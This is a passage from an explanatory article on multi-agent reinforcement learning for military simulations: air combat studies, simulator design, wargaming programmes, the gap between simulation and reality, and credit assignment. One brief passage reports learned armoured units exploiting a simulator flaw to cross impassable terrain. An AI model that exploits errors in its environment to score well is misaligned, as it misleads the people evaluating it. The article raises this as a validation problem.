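# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in military simulation and the problem of assuring it

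## Background: learning agents, military simulations and assurance

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers learn by trial and error in the same environment. Defence researchers use it to train simulated aircraft, vehicles and ground units to fight or manoeuvre together without scripting each unit's actions. The resulting team behaviour is hard to predict from the individual units, and much research now examines how people could come to trust it.

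Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set three simulated fighters against three others. Each side had a mix of F-16s and slower A-4 Skyhawks, which started from random positions and carried only cannon. Neural networks (large formulas whose numbers are adjusted by training) controlled every aircraft, and nobody scripted manoeuvres for either side. Across 1,000 fights, the blue team destroyed all its opponents 90% of the time, lost all its own aircraft 7% of the time and drew the rest.

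The 90% rate comes from 1,000 fights, so its margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. The larger limitation is that the rate was measured in one particular setup. The blue team had a learned commander, a policy that picked a style of flying to suit the situation, while the red team drew its styles at random in fixed proportions. The result also depends on the cannon model, whose danger zone reaches 3.5 km. Each simulation step under fire inside that zone destroys an aircraft with 80% probability. A step lasts a hundredth of a second, so three steps are almost always fatal, although real shells would need several seconds to travel 3.5 km. These simplifications are ordinary in research, but they mean the result supports a claim only about these policies, against these opponents, in this simulator, and any claim about tactics, purchases or real aircraft needs more evidence.

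### Simulated forces and the cost of scripting them

The six-aircraft fight is a small constructive simulation. The US Department of Defense's modelling glossary (DoD, 1998) classifies simulations by whether the people and equipment in them are real. In a live simulation, such as a field exercise, real people operate real equipment, while in a virtual one, such as a flight simulator, real people operate simulated equipment. In a constructive simulation, both the people and the equipment are simulated. Real people may give it inputs, such as an order to advance, but they take no part in determining the outcome. DoD acknowledges that the categories have no sharp boundaries, and in practice a pilot in a flight simulator often fights opponents generated by a constructive simulation.

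A wargame may run on the same software, but its focus is the players' decisions. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024) quotes US joint planning doctrine, which defines wargames as representations of conflict in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. Black, a Marine Corps officer, accepts that wargames cannot predict real events and values them for what they reveal about how people may decide in war. He also argues that a capable enough program could replace a player for some purposes. The game then yields less insight into human decisions, and its value depends more on whether the program decides as a real commander would.

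Computer-generated forces are simulated units controlled by a program. Most still run on scripts, which are if-then rules or diagrams that fix which action follows which condition. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020) describes how a script for a simulated air opponent is written. A training specialist writes down the behaviour that an exercise needs, a subject matter expert refines it, a programmer turns it into code, and all three then test and repair it together. These people are scarce and have to wait for one another. Experts also find it hard to state in advance what they would do in every situation, so gaps tend to surface only in testing, and the team then has to revise the script. Real tactics and equipment also keep changing, and Toubman cites a reuse rate for finished models as low as 10 to 15%.

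Scripted opponents take a lot of work to build, yet are often dull to fight. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, report in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* that pilots train against forces that act predictably, so instructors have to steer many of them by hand. The same group gave this as a reason to build a learning system in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023). Toubman adds that trainees may start to exploit patterns in the script and neglect the skill they are meant to practise. The problem is not limited to aircraft. In *Adaptive Synthetic Characters for Military Training*, Ustun, Kumar and Reilly (2021) call even the best hand-built characters brittle because they cannot adapt to experience.

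A large advantage of scripts is that people can read them. When a scripted aircraft does something odd, a programmer can find the rule responsible and trigger it again with the same inputs. *Are We Machine Learning Yet?* (van Oijen and Toubman, 2021) points out that an instructor who wants to create one exact situation, or an enemy that follows doctrine, has good reason to avoid a learning system. Adding rules that such a system must obey leaves it less room to find anything new.

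### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), the designer specifies how to score what happens instead of writing a script, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the process as a loop. An agent, meaning one decision-maker, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The agent then updates its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into its next action, and the loop begins again. A state contains everything about the simulated world at one moment. The agent often receives only part of this, called its observation.

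The attack policy in the three-against-three fights provides an example of a reward. An aircraft loses 5 points if it crashes or an opponent destroys it, and 0.1 for every shot. It gains between 1 and 10 points for a kill, with the full 10 for a kill from directly behind. It also gains up to 0.05 points per step for being in a good position. This scoring gives the aircraft an incentive to get behind its enemy without a rule requiring it.

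An agent that cared only about the next reward would fly badly, because good positions take time to reach. RL therefore maximises the discounted return, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Selmonaj and colleagues used 0.995. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts about 61% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts less than 1% as much. Most simulations involve chance, so the goal is the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

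For one agent that sees the whole state, the standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the present state holds all the information that bears on what comes next, so that the history can be ignored. Several agents with partial views need a larger model, the partially observable Markov game:

G = (N, S, {Aᵢ}, {Ωᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, ρ, {Rᵢ}, γ)

On the aircraft example, the symbols mean the following.

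- N is the set of agents, here aircraft 1 to 6. If the red policies are fixed, one can also count only the three blue aircraft and treat the red ones as part of the environment.
- S is the set of possible states. One state lists the position, speed, heading and so on of all six aircraft.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to aircraft i: settings for ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle, and whether to fire.
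- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that aircraft i could receive, and Oᵢ gives the probability of each one in each state.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions of all six aircraft together. The flight physics belongs here, and so does the cannon's 80%.
- ρ (rho) is the probability distribution over starting states, here the random positions.
- Rᵢ is the reward function of aircraft i. It too depends on what everyone does.
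- γ is the discount factor from above.

At each step every aircraft receives its own observation oᵢ and draws an action aᵢ from its own policy πᵢ. Together the six actions form the joint action **a**, and P produces the next state. Aircraft i tries to maximise its expected return from the starting state s:

Vᵢ(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, **a**ₜ, sₜ₊₁) | s₀ = s ]

The probability of a joint action is the product of the separate probabilities, π₁(a₁|o₁) × π₂(a₂|o₂) and so on, because the aircraft choose simultaneously. None of them can wait to see what a wingman does, so any coordination has to come from what they learned beforehand and what they can currently observe.

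### Why several learners are harder than one

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of aircraft. If each aircraft had only five moves (turn left, turn right, climb, dive and fire), six aircraft would have 5⁶ = 15,625 joint actions at every step, and a ten-against-ten battle would have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. No algorithm can try them all, and Maisonhaute and colleagues warn that methods which reason over the joint action become impractical as teams grow.

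The agents also work from partial views, partly by design. When the blue commander policy chooses for one aircraft, it receives data about that aircraft, its two closest opponents and its nearest teammate. In a three-against-three fight, this leaves out one opponent and one teammate. The policy therefore has to treat situations that differ only in the positions of those two aircraft alike, even when the right choice differs. The policies that fly the aircraft receive data only on their own aircraft and the nearest opponent. Selmonaj and colleagues limited the data because they thought information about more aircraft might act as noise and interfere with precise control.

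Multi-agent learning also faces non-stationarity, or the "moving target" problem. A single learner can usually assume that the rules of its environment stay fixed, so an action that worked before will work about as well again. With several learners this assumption fails, even though the physics never changes, because the other learners change their behaviour. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If one player always plays rock, the other should learn to play paper, but once the first player adjusts, paper is no longer the right answer. The same problem arises between teammates. If blue 1 learns to break left because blue 2 reliably covers its right, and a few updates later blue 2 goes hunting instead, the same left turn in the same position gets blue 1 killed. For blue 1 the environment has changed, and part of its experience is out of date. Freezing the policies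 at the end of training stops this drift within the team, but an opponent, human or machine, may still go on learning.

### Emergent behaviour and assurance

Emergent behaviour here means a team-level pattern that no single agent's rules or reward specify. Designers usually hope for some of it, in the form of teamwork that nobody scripted, but it can be missed in the figures that people look at first, such as the win rate. Selmonaj and colleagues trained their commanders with two different algorithms, using the same rewards and the same opponents. In three-against-three fights the resulting teams won 90% and 88% of the time, a gap small enough to be chance. Yet one team used its attack policy 76% of the time and the other only 56%, with the second team instead making more use of a policy that manoeuvres for position behind the enemy. The reward does not set these proportions. A pilot who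 trained against both teams might well feel that they were two different enemies, despite their similar win rates.

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in stated conditions. Engineers divide much of the work into verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification or model fits the real purpose. They can begin both by reading a script's rules, but a neural network has no such rules to read. Toubman worries that learned solutions may become too clever for people to understand and validate. For much the same reason, Reinisch, Ruther and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-Generated Forces Team Behavior within Air Combat Simulations*, expect learned air combat forces to need extensive verification before practical use. They built their simulated teams from expert knowledge instead.

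The words "acceptably in stated conditions" tie assurance to a purpose. DoD accreditation likewise certifies officially that a simulation is acceptable "for a specific purpose". Learned teams have two broad purposes, which need different evidence.

In one, the agents stay inside the simulator and inform people. Van Oijen and Toubman list uses of this kind: providing opponents for trainees, searching for tactics for a new aircraft, and probing a plan for weaknesses with simulated enemies. A person still makes the decision, so the assurance task is to show that the simulated result is a sound reason for it. The simulator has to be accurate in the respects that affect the answer. If a study asked whether to buy more F-16s or more A-4s, for instance, a simulated cannon that kills almost instantly at 3.5 km could favour whichever aircraft points its nose at the other first. The simulated enemy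 has to be plausible, and the finding should hold up against different opponents or after a fresh training run. Winning may not be the aim, since a training opponent that beats every pilot in seconds teaches them very little.

In the other, engineers move the trained policy out of the simulator to control real vehicles or aircraft. The behaviour itself then has to be acceptable under real physics, with real sensors and radio links. Van Oijen and Toubman caution that a policy can fit its training environment too closely and act differently elsewhere, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether it will, so engineers have to test it in the environment where it will run. An average result is not enough either. The blue team's 7% of defeats would be harmless in a practice opponent, but before putting those policies in a real aircraft, engineers would want to know what went wrong in each of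 those 70 fights and what would keep the aircraft within safe limits if it happened again.

The same algorithm can serve both purposes. Van Oijen and Toubman cite a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held to advance autonomous air combat, and note that the techniques might also be used for training. However, evidence that an algorithm works for one purpose does not necessarily apply to the other. A study showing that pilots learn well against a simulated team would not establish whether the team's policies could safely fly a real aircraft.

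## The simulators and how far their results carry over to real units

Teams of learned agents train in a simulator, whether they are later used to inform a purchase or to fly a real aircraft. A policy learns about radar, missiles and terrain only from what the simulator calculates, so the simulator's simplifications shape its behaviour. Designers accept many of these simplifications to make the simulator run faster.

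### One simulation step

BVR Sim is an open-source simulator for air combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight with radar and missiles at distances too great to see each other. The program runs in a loop, and each pass covers 0.4 seconds of simulated time in the benchmark scenarios (Sun and Tan, 2026, *BVR Sim*).

At the start of each pass, the policy picks one of 15 heading changes, one of 15 altitude changes and one of nine speed changes for each aircraft, and decides whether to fire, which makes 4,050 possible actions per aircraft. A conventional autopilot turns the choice into settings for the control surfaces and throttle. JSBSim, an open-source library that calculates how forces move an aircraft, then works out the motion over the 0.4 seconds until the next decision, in at least 20 steps of at most 0.02 seconds each. A jet flying at 300 metres per second covers 120 metres between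 decisions.

Next the program updates the sensors to determine which enemies each aircraft has detected and can shoot at. It then resolves the engagements. BVR Sim calculates each missile's flight from thrust, drag and gravity, so a missile launched from too far away runs out of energy.

Many simulators use a single probability instead. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and destroys the target if the number is below the hit probability p. Against n independent shots, the chance of destroying the target is

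1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

so two missiles with p = 0.7 succeed 91% of the time. This is much faster than calculating a missile's path, but it packs all the physics of pursuit and evasion into p, and somebody has to choose that number.

The program then calculates the rewards. In BVR Sim, the reward of aircraft i is a weighted sum, rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼrᵢⱼ, of terms for things such as position, missile hits and survival. The designer sets the weights wⱼ. If the fight is not over, the policy receives new observations and the loop starts again.

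### Speed against detail

The result of a battle depends on luck and on hundreds of decisions by every unit, so the algorithm has to compare many battles to learn which decisions were good. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) write in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* that this takes millions or even billions of steps. At the US Army Research Laboratory, they ran 8 million steps a day, or 12,800 battles, on 35 parallel processes. Their agents needed over 40 million steps to perform satisfactorily, so one training run took at least five days. With one decision every 0.4 seconds, 40 million steps would take 185 days in real time. Researchers also often have to adjust the reward and start training again.

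All this favours simple models. Extra detail adds computing time to every step, so agents get less practice in the same time.

Goecks and colleagues found no simulator that had realistic combat, ran faster than real time, could run in many copies, let them randomise conditions and had an interface for learning software, so they adapted the video game *StarCraft II*. On its largest map they built TigerClaw, a scenario in which a brigade attacks across a dry riverbed. The game's siege tanks stood in for armour and its Banshee aircraft for army aviation. The team took weapon ranges from open sources but estimated damage and health to make the fight challenging for both sides, which makes the casualty counts weak evidence about a real brigade. The trained AI commander scored slightly better than a human player, who fought only 10 battles.

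The same group trained a commander for TigerClaw in OpSim, a military planning simulator. In 100 test battles, the trained commander lost an average of 0.4 units and destroyed 8.4 enemy units, while a commander that followed doctrinal rules lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. A military simulator can therefore be fast enough for learning, although the group had to add the interface for it, and each unit had only 12 simple actions.

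BVR Sim keeps detailed flight physics, which slows it somewhat. On one desktop processor, its faster version completes 261 steps per second with one aircraft on each side, or 104 times real time. With ten on each side, it completes about 55 steps per second, though this varied widely between measurements.

The battle simulator TABX (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) is far more abstract. Units move in four directions, turn, and strike or heal whoever stands in a zone in front of them, on terrain that includes lava and swamps. The whole program runs on a graphics processor, which can advance many battles at once. Lee and colleagues found that total speed kept rising as they added parallel battles.

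Chance, Pender and colleagues, in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, trained agents in two simulators. One was *Command: Modern Operations*, a commercial wargame whose users include the US armed forces and the UK Ministry of Defence. The other was their company's Rapid Exploratory Modelling Toolset (RET), which uses generic units and weapons. RET ran almost nine times as many steps per second as *Command* on the same type of cloud computer.

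| Simulator | How it models combat | Battle used for training | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StarCraft II* | Game units with new ranges, speeds and damage | Brigade attack | About 93 steps per second over 35 processes |
| OpSim | Military units with sensors, fuel and ammunition | The same brigade attack | About 1.3 battles per second over 39 processes |
| BVR Sim | JSBSim flight physics and missile flight | Two aircraft against two | About 144 steps per second in one process |
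| TABX | Abstract units and terrain zones | Small team battles | Rises with the number of parallel battles |
| RET | Generic units and weapons | Air strike on advancing armour | 735 steps per second over 128 copies |
| *Command: Modern Operations* | Probabilistic combat with a database of real equipment | Defence of a coastal area | 85 steps per second over three copies |

These speeds are only a rough guide, because the computers differ and a step covers 10 seconds of battle in RET but 0.4 seconds in BVR Sim.

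### Attaching learning to *Command: Modern Operations*

Chance and colleagues at the consultancy Frazer-Nash did the project for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. They wanted to help planners foresee how an enemy, Red, might respond to a plan by their own side, Blue.

The team ran the wargame's Professional Edition without graphics and wrapped it in PettingZoo, a standard software interface for multi-agent learning. The wrapper's two main functions are "reset", which starts a new battle, and "step", which passes the units' actions to the game, advances the clock, and returns observations and rewards. Standard learning software can then train agents in the wargame. The team used Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy.

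In the test scenario, Blue sends tanks and a frigate to seize a coastal area, and succeeds within an hour if Red does nothing. Red's units include a frigate and six F-35C fighters. At each step a Red unit can move 2 km north, south, east or west, or attack. It earns 0.5 points for a move and 5 for an attack. A win earns 100 points plus one for each of the 10,800 steps not yet used, so an early win is worth far more than any single move or attack.

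The team also tried a "curiosity" reward. A second neural network predicts the next state of the battle, and the agent gets a larger reward the further off the prediction is. As the network improves, familiar situations stop producing a reward, which encourages the agent to try something new. The team trained one agent on the battlefield rewards, one on curiosity and one on both, and tested each over 500 games. The agent with both rewards won 85% of its games, beating the other two by 18% and 14%. Training and testing took about 35 hours for 10.8 million steps.

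With only one agent per reward scheme, luck in training could explain part of the difference. The 85% also applies only to a single Blue plan, which Blue follows whatever Red does. This may be enough to show a planner that the plan has a weakness, but not how Red would fare against a commander who changed the plan after losing the first tanks.

### What the US armed forces have adopted

WarMatrix is the US Air Force's new wargaming system, which connects existing simulations and data with AI tools. The service first used it at GE 26, a two-week wargame with more than 150 participants that ended on 27 March 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), players completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of the war, and physics-based models informed the rulings on what happened. The Air Force credits AI with speeding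 up the analysis, but its account does not mention reinforcement learning.

A U.S. Air Force briefing on the system, *Department of the Air Force AI Strategy Fast Follow-Project WarMatrix*, mentions reinforcement learning only once, in an overview diagram where "Game Theory & Reinforcement Learning" is apparently a label for the module that generates courses of action. The briefing gives no algorithm, reward or test result. The early version it describes uses AFSIM, the Air Force's established framework for simulating missions, to determine the outcomes of engagements. A development roadmap for fiscal years 2026 to 2032 includes AI-generated courses of action and a mode for playing against AI.

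In its *RFI* (2025), a request for information, the U.S. Air Force asked industry for technologies that use reinforcement learning to build agents "capable of simulating realistic adversary behavior". It also asked for a system that could handle tens of thousands of entities and ideally run up to 10,000 times faster than real time. In April 2026 it told companies that it did not currently intend to follow up with a request for proposals.

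Speed has long been a problem in wargaming. Matthew Caffrey, a former chief of wargaming at the Air Force Research Laboratory, recalled in Military Times' *US Air Force wants AI to power high speed wargaming* (2025) that large models were too slow to adjudicate four moves in a week, so panels of experts did it instead. A simulation running at 10,000 times real time would complete a 24-hour move in less than nine seconds.

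Existing learning experiments are well short of simulating tens of thousands of entities at 10,000 times real time. BVR Sim ran ten-against-ten fights at about 22 times real time. In OpSim, each process may have reached about 1,000 times real time, if every TigerClaw battle lasted its full eight hours. Reaching the target would probably take much coarser models, or the combined speed of many simulations running in parallel.

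Even less is public about Ender's Foundry, one of seven projects in the US military's 2026 AI strategy. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* gives it one sentence, about accelerating AI-enabled simulation and the feedback between developing simulations and using them. In May 2026, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* described its purpose as faster AI-enabled simulation and testing. Neither account specifies whether the project's simulated forces will learn, or how.

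An AI opponent in a military wargame may use methods other than reinforcement learning. The Marine Corps scheduled a tournament from December 2026 to April 2027 in which people play against an AI in *Command Professional Edition*. The announcement, quoted in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026), attributes the AI's play to strategic reasoning and computational game theory. It does not mention reinforcement learning, so a win for the AI would not by itself be evidence for forces trained that way.

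### The gap between simulation and reality

The reality gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in the real world. Small errors can produce a large gap because they accumulate. If each step of a simulation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of differing from the real one, the chance that a simulated and a real flight stay identical for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Many differences do no harm because the policy keeps observing and can correct its course, but the harmful ones put it in situations that did not occur in training.

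Some of the gaps in the simulators are physical. Sun and Tan list communications, electronic warfare, weather and terrain masking among the effects that BVR Sim models incompletely. If teammates' positions always arrive instantly during training, an agent doesn't learn what to do when the radio link fails. Leaving out sensor error causes a similar problem. In the coastal scenario, Red's units received the distance and position of every other unit, whereas real sensors miss targets, report them late and confuse one with another.

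People are harder still to simulate. RET leaves out morale, fatigue and experience, and the Blue side in the coastal scenario never reacts. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026), the Air Force official Eliahu Niewood calls the fog of war "not something we really know how to incorporate". He hopes AI personas of commanders might help, but somebody would have to validate the personas too, by showing that they decide as real commanders do.

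Sun and Tan measured a small version of the gap between simulated and real aircraft, working entirely in simulation. They trained a policy to fly only the F-16, then had it fly four other simulated aircraft against a fixed scripted opponent, with 960 fights in each. With an autopilot adjusted to each aircraft, the policy won 45.5% of these fights on average, compared with 52.8% in the F-16. With the F-16's autopilot settings in every aircraft, the average fell to 13.2%, and the policy won none in the F-22.

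This suggests that tactical choices such as "turn left and climb" can carry over if a conventional controller handles the differences between aircraft. But the win rates also depend on the aircraft. With the right autopilot, the policy won 80% of its fights in the F-22, more than in the F-16 it had trained on, and a scripted pilot also did best in the F-22. All five aircraft were JSBSim models, so the experiment did not test the effect of errors common to all the models.

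### Domain randomisation and validation

Domain randomisation is a common way to prepare a policy for conditions that the designer cannot predict exactly. The program draws new simulator settings for every training battle, so the policy cannot rely on any one set. If ξ (xi) stands for the settings and p(ξ) for the distribution that the designer draws them from, training looks for the policy π that maximises

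E[ V(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

where V is the expected return under those settings. For the cannon in the three-against-three fights, a designer might draw the kill probability from a range of 5% to 80% and vary the reach as well. A policy that did well across these ranges would depend less on the original setting.

Randomisation covers only what the designer thinks to vary. If the simulator does not model radio failures, varying the cannon settings will not prepare a team for them. A team can also score well on average but poorly under a few settings. Very wide ranges can make the task too hard to learn.

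Lee and colleagues tested the method in TABX, averaging their results over five training runs. They varied either the terrain or the units' health, speed and damage, then tested the trained teams in unfamiliar scenarios. When the units varied, plain randomisation did better than methods that replay the scenarios most useful for learning. With every method, though, the teams won less than half their battles on average when the test units had unfamiliar specifications, even though their opponents were set to a "novice" level. With most methods, the teams did much better on new terrain. If this holds in more realistic simulators, trained teams may find it harder to handle a change in their own equipment than a change of battlefield.

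Simulator validation checks the accuracy of the model. In the simplest case, engineers give the simulator the same starting conditions and control inputs as a real test, then compare the outputs. They might check a simulated turn against a recorded one, or a simulated radar's detection range against trials. Chance affects many results, so they need to repeat the runs. They also need to state in advance how large an error the intended use can tolerate. The comparison supports the model only within the range of conditions they tested.

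Sun and Tan ran what they call a qualitative sanity check on their missile model. They simulated a launch from about 16 nautical miles under two guidance methods, and the more elaborate method cut the time to impact from 36 to 28 seconds. This is plausible, but the check is limited because it compares one simulation with another and not with a real missile.

Learning makes validation harder because a learning algorithm searches for whatever scores well, including behaviour that exploits errors in the simulator. Engineers may have validated the simulator for the manoeuvres that scripted forces perform, but a learned force may do something else. In early experiments by Goecks and colleagues, for example, armoured units learned to cross terrain that should have been impassable. Engineers therefore have to validate the simulator again after training, under the conditions that the learned policy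 reaches.

There is hardly any data for checking simulations of whole campaigns, because nobody can rerun a war the way engineers can fly an aircraft again to check its turn rate. Losey reports a related difficulty with China, which has not recently fought a major regional conflict that the US could observe.

### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

DARPA has taken AI pilots from simulation into real jets. The effort began with AlphaDogfight, a competition in which a Heron Systems program beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 in a simulator, as Goecks and colleagues recount. In 2023, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme began using algorithms to fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft, in close-range combat manoeuvres. In those tests it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter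 jet with AI*.

More detailed numbers exist for a later, narrower task. In April 2026, an AI agent on the X-62A used data from an infrared sensor pod to find and intercept a crewed T-38 jet. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. The agent had to act on a real sensor's output in real time, which no simulator can fully test. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts, and even 27 successes in 27 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%.

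By July 2026 the tests had moved beyond this one special aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent, supervised by a person, was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet that engineers had converted under a programme called VENOM. These flights began with single aircraft, and Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* describes a plan to progress to several at once. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* identifies combat beyond visual range as the next step. The flights so far are evidence that software can fly a fighter through difficult manoeuvres, but not yet that a learned team can coordinate in the air.

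The term "AI agent" can refer to a trained policy, a set of hand-written rules or a mixture, so it doesn't establish whether a behaviour was learned. Trials of drone swarms are similarly ambiguous, since eight drones can search an area together because a programmer divided the map among them beforehand. Engineers could learn a good deal about radio links, navigation and supervision from a successful trial of that kind, but nothing about learned teamwork. A trial report can count as evidence for multi-agent learning only if it specifies which decisions came from a trained policy.

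### When a finding is about the model's rules

A wargame finding may be true only under the simulator's rules, so it has a transfer problem even if no policy is ever used outside the simulation. Lee and colleagues discourage anyone from treating results from TABX as evidence about military capability, because its abstractions "bear no resemblance to real military systems".

More realistic simulators reduce the problem but do not remove it. In RET, Chance and colleagues trained a Red force to stop an armoured advance, and it won 91% of its battles, compared with 27% for a human-written plan. Its aircraft for attacking air defences learned to wait at the edge of the defences' range until they could all strike together. RET gives each generic weapon a fixed maximum range, so there is an exact edge to wait at. A real missile's reach depends on the target's speed and course, among other things,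 and a Red commander would not know it precisely. The tactic sounds sensible and might still work under those conditions, but it might instead depend on the exact edge.

An analyst can check whether the tactic's success depends on the range boundary by changing the rule. If the tactic still wins when ranges vary from battle to battle and Red has only a rough estimate of them, the boundary was probably not the cause. Testing the tactic in a second simulator with different assumptions would be a stronger check. Goecks and colleagues came close to this when they built TigerClaw in both *StarCraft II* and OpSim, but they used different rewards and actions in each, so one set of results can't be used to check the other.

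The same question will arise on a larger scale with WarMatrix. According to DSEI Gateway, the Air Force wants to run many versions of a wargame with automatic adjudication, vary equipment capabilities to see what changes the outcome, and pass the data to its modelling work. Such runs could show which assumptions matter most, and the players' choices would provide new information about how people make decisions. But the outcomes would not be independent evidence about combat. If AFSIM overestimates a missile's performance, every automated ruling will repeat the error, and running the wargame thousands of times will make the result look more certain without correcting it.

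## How a team of units learns to act together

A trained team's behaviour depends on the learning algorithm as well as the simulator. The algorithm determines what each unit can learn from, how each unit shares in the team's reward and, in some cases, whether the team finds the best joint plan.

### The training loop

Nearly all methods repeat the same loop.

1. The program runs a simulated battle from start to finish, which is called an episode. The policies make some choices at random, so that the team also tries actions it does not yet rate highly.
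2. The program stores what each unit observed, did and received.
3. The learning algorithm compares these results with its earlier estimates. It then slightly adjusts the numbers in the neural networks, so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely.
4. The updated policies fight the next battles.

Random choices lower the team's score, so researchers test it separately with exploration switched off. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) paused training every 10,000 steps to run 32 such test battles.

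Algorithms differ in how long they keep stored battles. Some reuse a large memory of past battles, which lets them learn more from each run of a slow simulator. But a unit's teammates may have behaved differently in those battles than they do now, so part of the memory is out of date. Others learn only from the latest batch and then discard it, which keeps the data current but requires more simulation.

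### Central control, independent learning and a mixture

In the most centralised arrangement, one controller receives every unit's observations and chooses the joint action. The team becomes a single learner, so units no longer have to adapt to teammates whose behaviour changes as they learn. The drawback is the number of joint actions, which reaches 66 billion for just three BVR Sim aircraft.

A central controller also needs constant communication in the field. Every unit has to send its observations and receive an order at each decision, so a unit whose link is jammed has no instructions. Messages in a simulator can be instant and unlimited, so central control may be acceptable for a practice opponent. In a study of tactics, however, an enemy that shares everything instantly might coordinate better than any real force could.

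Independent learners need no communication in training or in the field. Each unit learns from its own observations and rewards, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that this treatment is exactly right if the teammates' policies are frozen, but wrong if they are learning too. Independent learning therefore has no general guarantee of settling on good behaviour, although it often works well in practice.

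Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is a compromise in which the learning algorithm can use the whole state during training, but each finished policy acts only on its own unit's observations. CTDE needs shared information only in the simulator, where it is easy to provide. If the units will have radios, the designer can add messages to their observations and make some arrive late or not at all. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that CTDE requires a separate training phase, which rules it out for units that have to learn while they operate.

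Units that choose separately can know the best joint score and still not know what to do. Suppose two vehicles score 10 if they pass a hill on the same side, whether left or right. A central controller would pick one side for both, but two vehicles choosing on their own may go different ways. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating the team as one decision-maker preserves the value of the best plan but loses the information about which of several equally good plans each unit will follow.

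### Which unit earned the reward?

Teams often train on a shared reward, so that no unit gains by letting the others down. But the algorithm can't determine from the shared reward alone which unit earned it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents collecting resources. Agent A sees a resource and moves away from it, while agent B picks up another one. The team gains a point, so the algorithm may reinforce A's mistake.

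A unit may be rewarded for a mistake because a teammate succeeded. Over many episodes these errors tend to average out, because the mistake will also coincide with the teammate's failures. The averaging takes longer in larger teams, where each unit contributes a smaller part of the total. Delay also makes it harder to credit the right action, since a missile hit may depend on a turn that another aircraft made a minute earlier.

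Individual rewards make it clearer how much each agent contributed, but they can change which behaviour is best. In a similar task, Maisonhaute and colleagues note that agents with a shared reward should divide the resources among themselves to finish quickly. With individual rewards, an agent may do better by first taking the resource closest to its teammate, even if the whole job takes longer.

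Another solution is to keep the shared reward and estimate what would have happened if one unit had acted differently. Suppose the algorithm estimates a team return of 6 if blue 2 fires, and an average of 5.5 over all the actions blue 2 could have chosen, with the other units' actions unchanged. Firing then gets a credit of 0.5, the difference between the two. COMA, a method that Rashid and colleagues compare with their own, works this way. The estimates have to be accurate, though, and they get harder to learn as the team grows.

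### Q-learning and QMIX

Value-based methods learn how good each action is and then choose the best one. In Q-learning, Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-rated action at every later step. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

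Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each new result moves the estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best next action has a value of 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 5 to 5.5. In deep Q-learning, a neural network replaces the table of values, and training reduces the squared difference between its estimates and these targets.

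A team has too many joint actions to learn a single Q for all of them. Value decomposition networks (VDN) instead give each unit its own value Qᵢ, based on its own observations, and add these up to estimate the team's value. Each unit can then maximise its own Qᵢ without consulting the others.

Adding the agents' values together is too simple for some tasks. Rashid and colleagues built a game in which the first agent chooses between two rounds. One round always gives a reward of 7. The other gives 8 if both agents pick action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN estimated the 8 as about 6.5, so its team chose the round with the guaranteed 7. Rashid and colleagues' own method, QMIX, learned the right value, and its team earned 8.

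QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network, written here as f:

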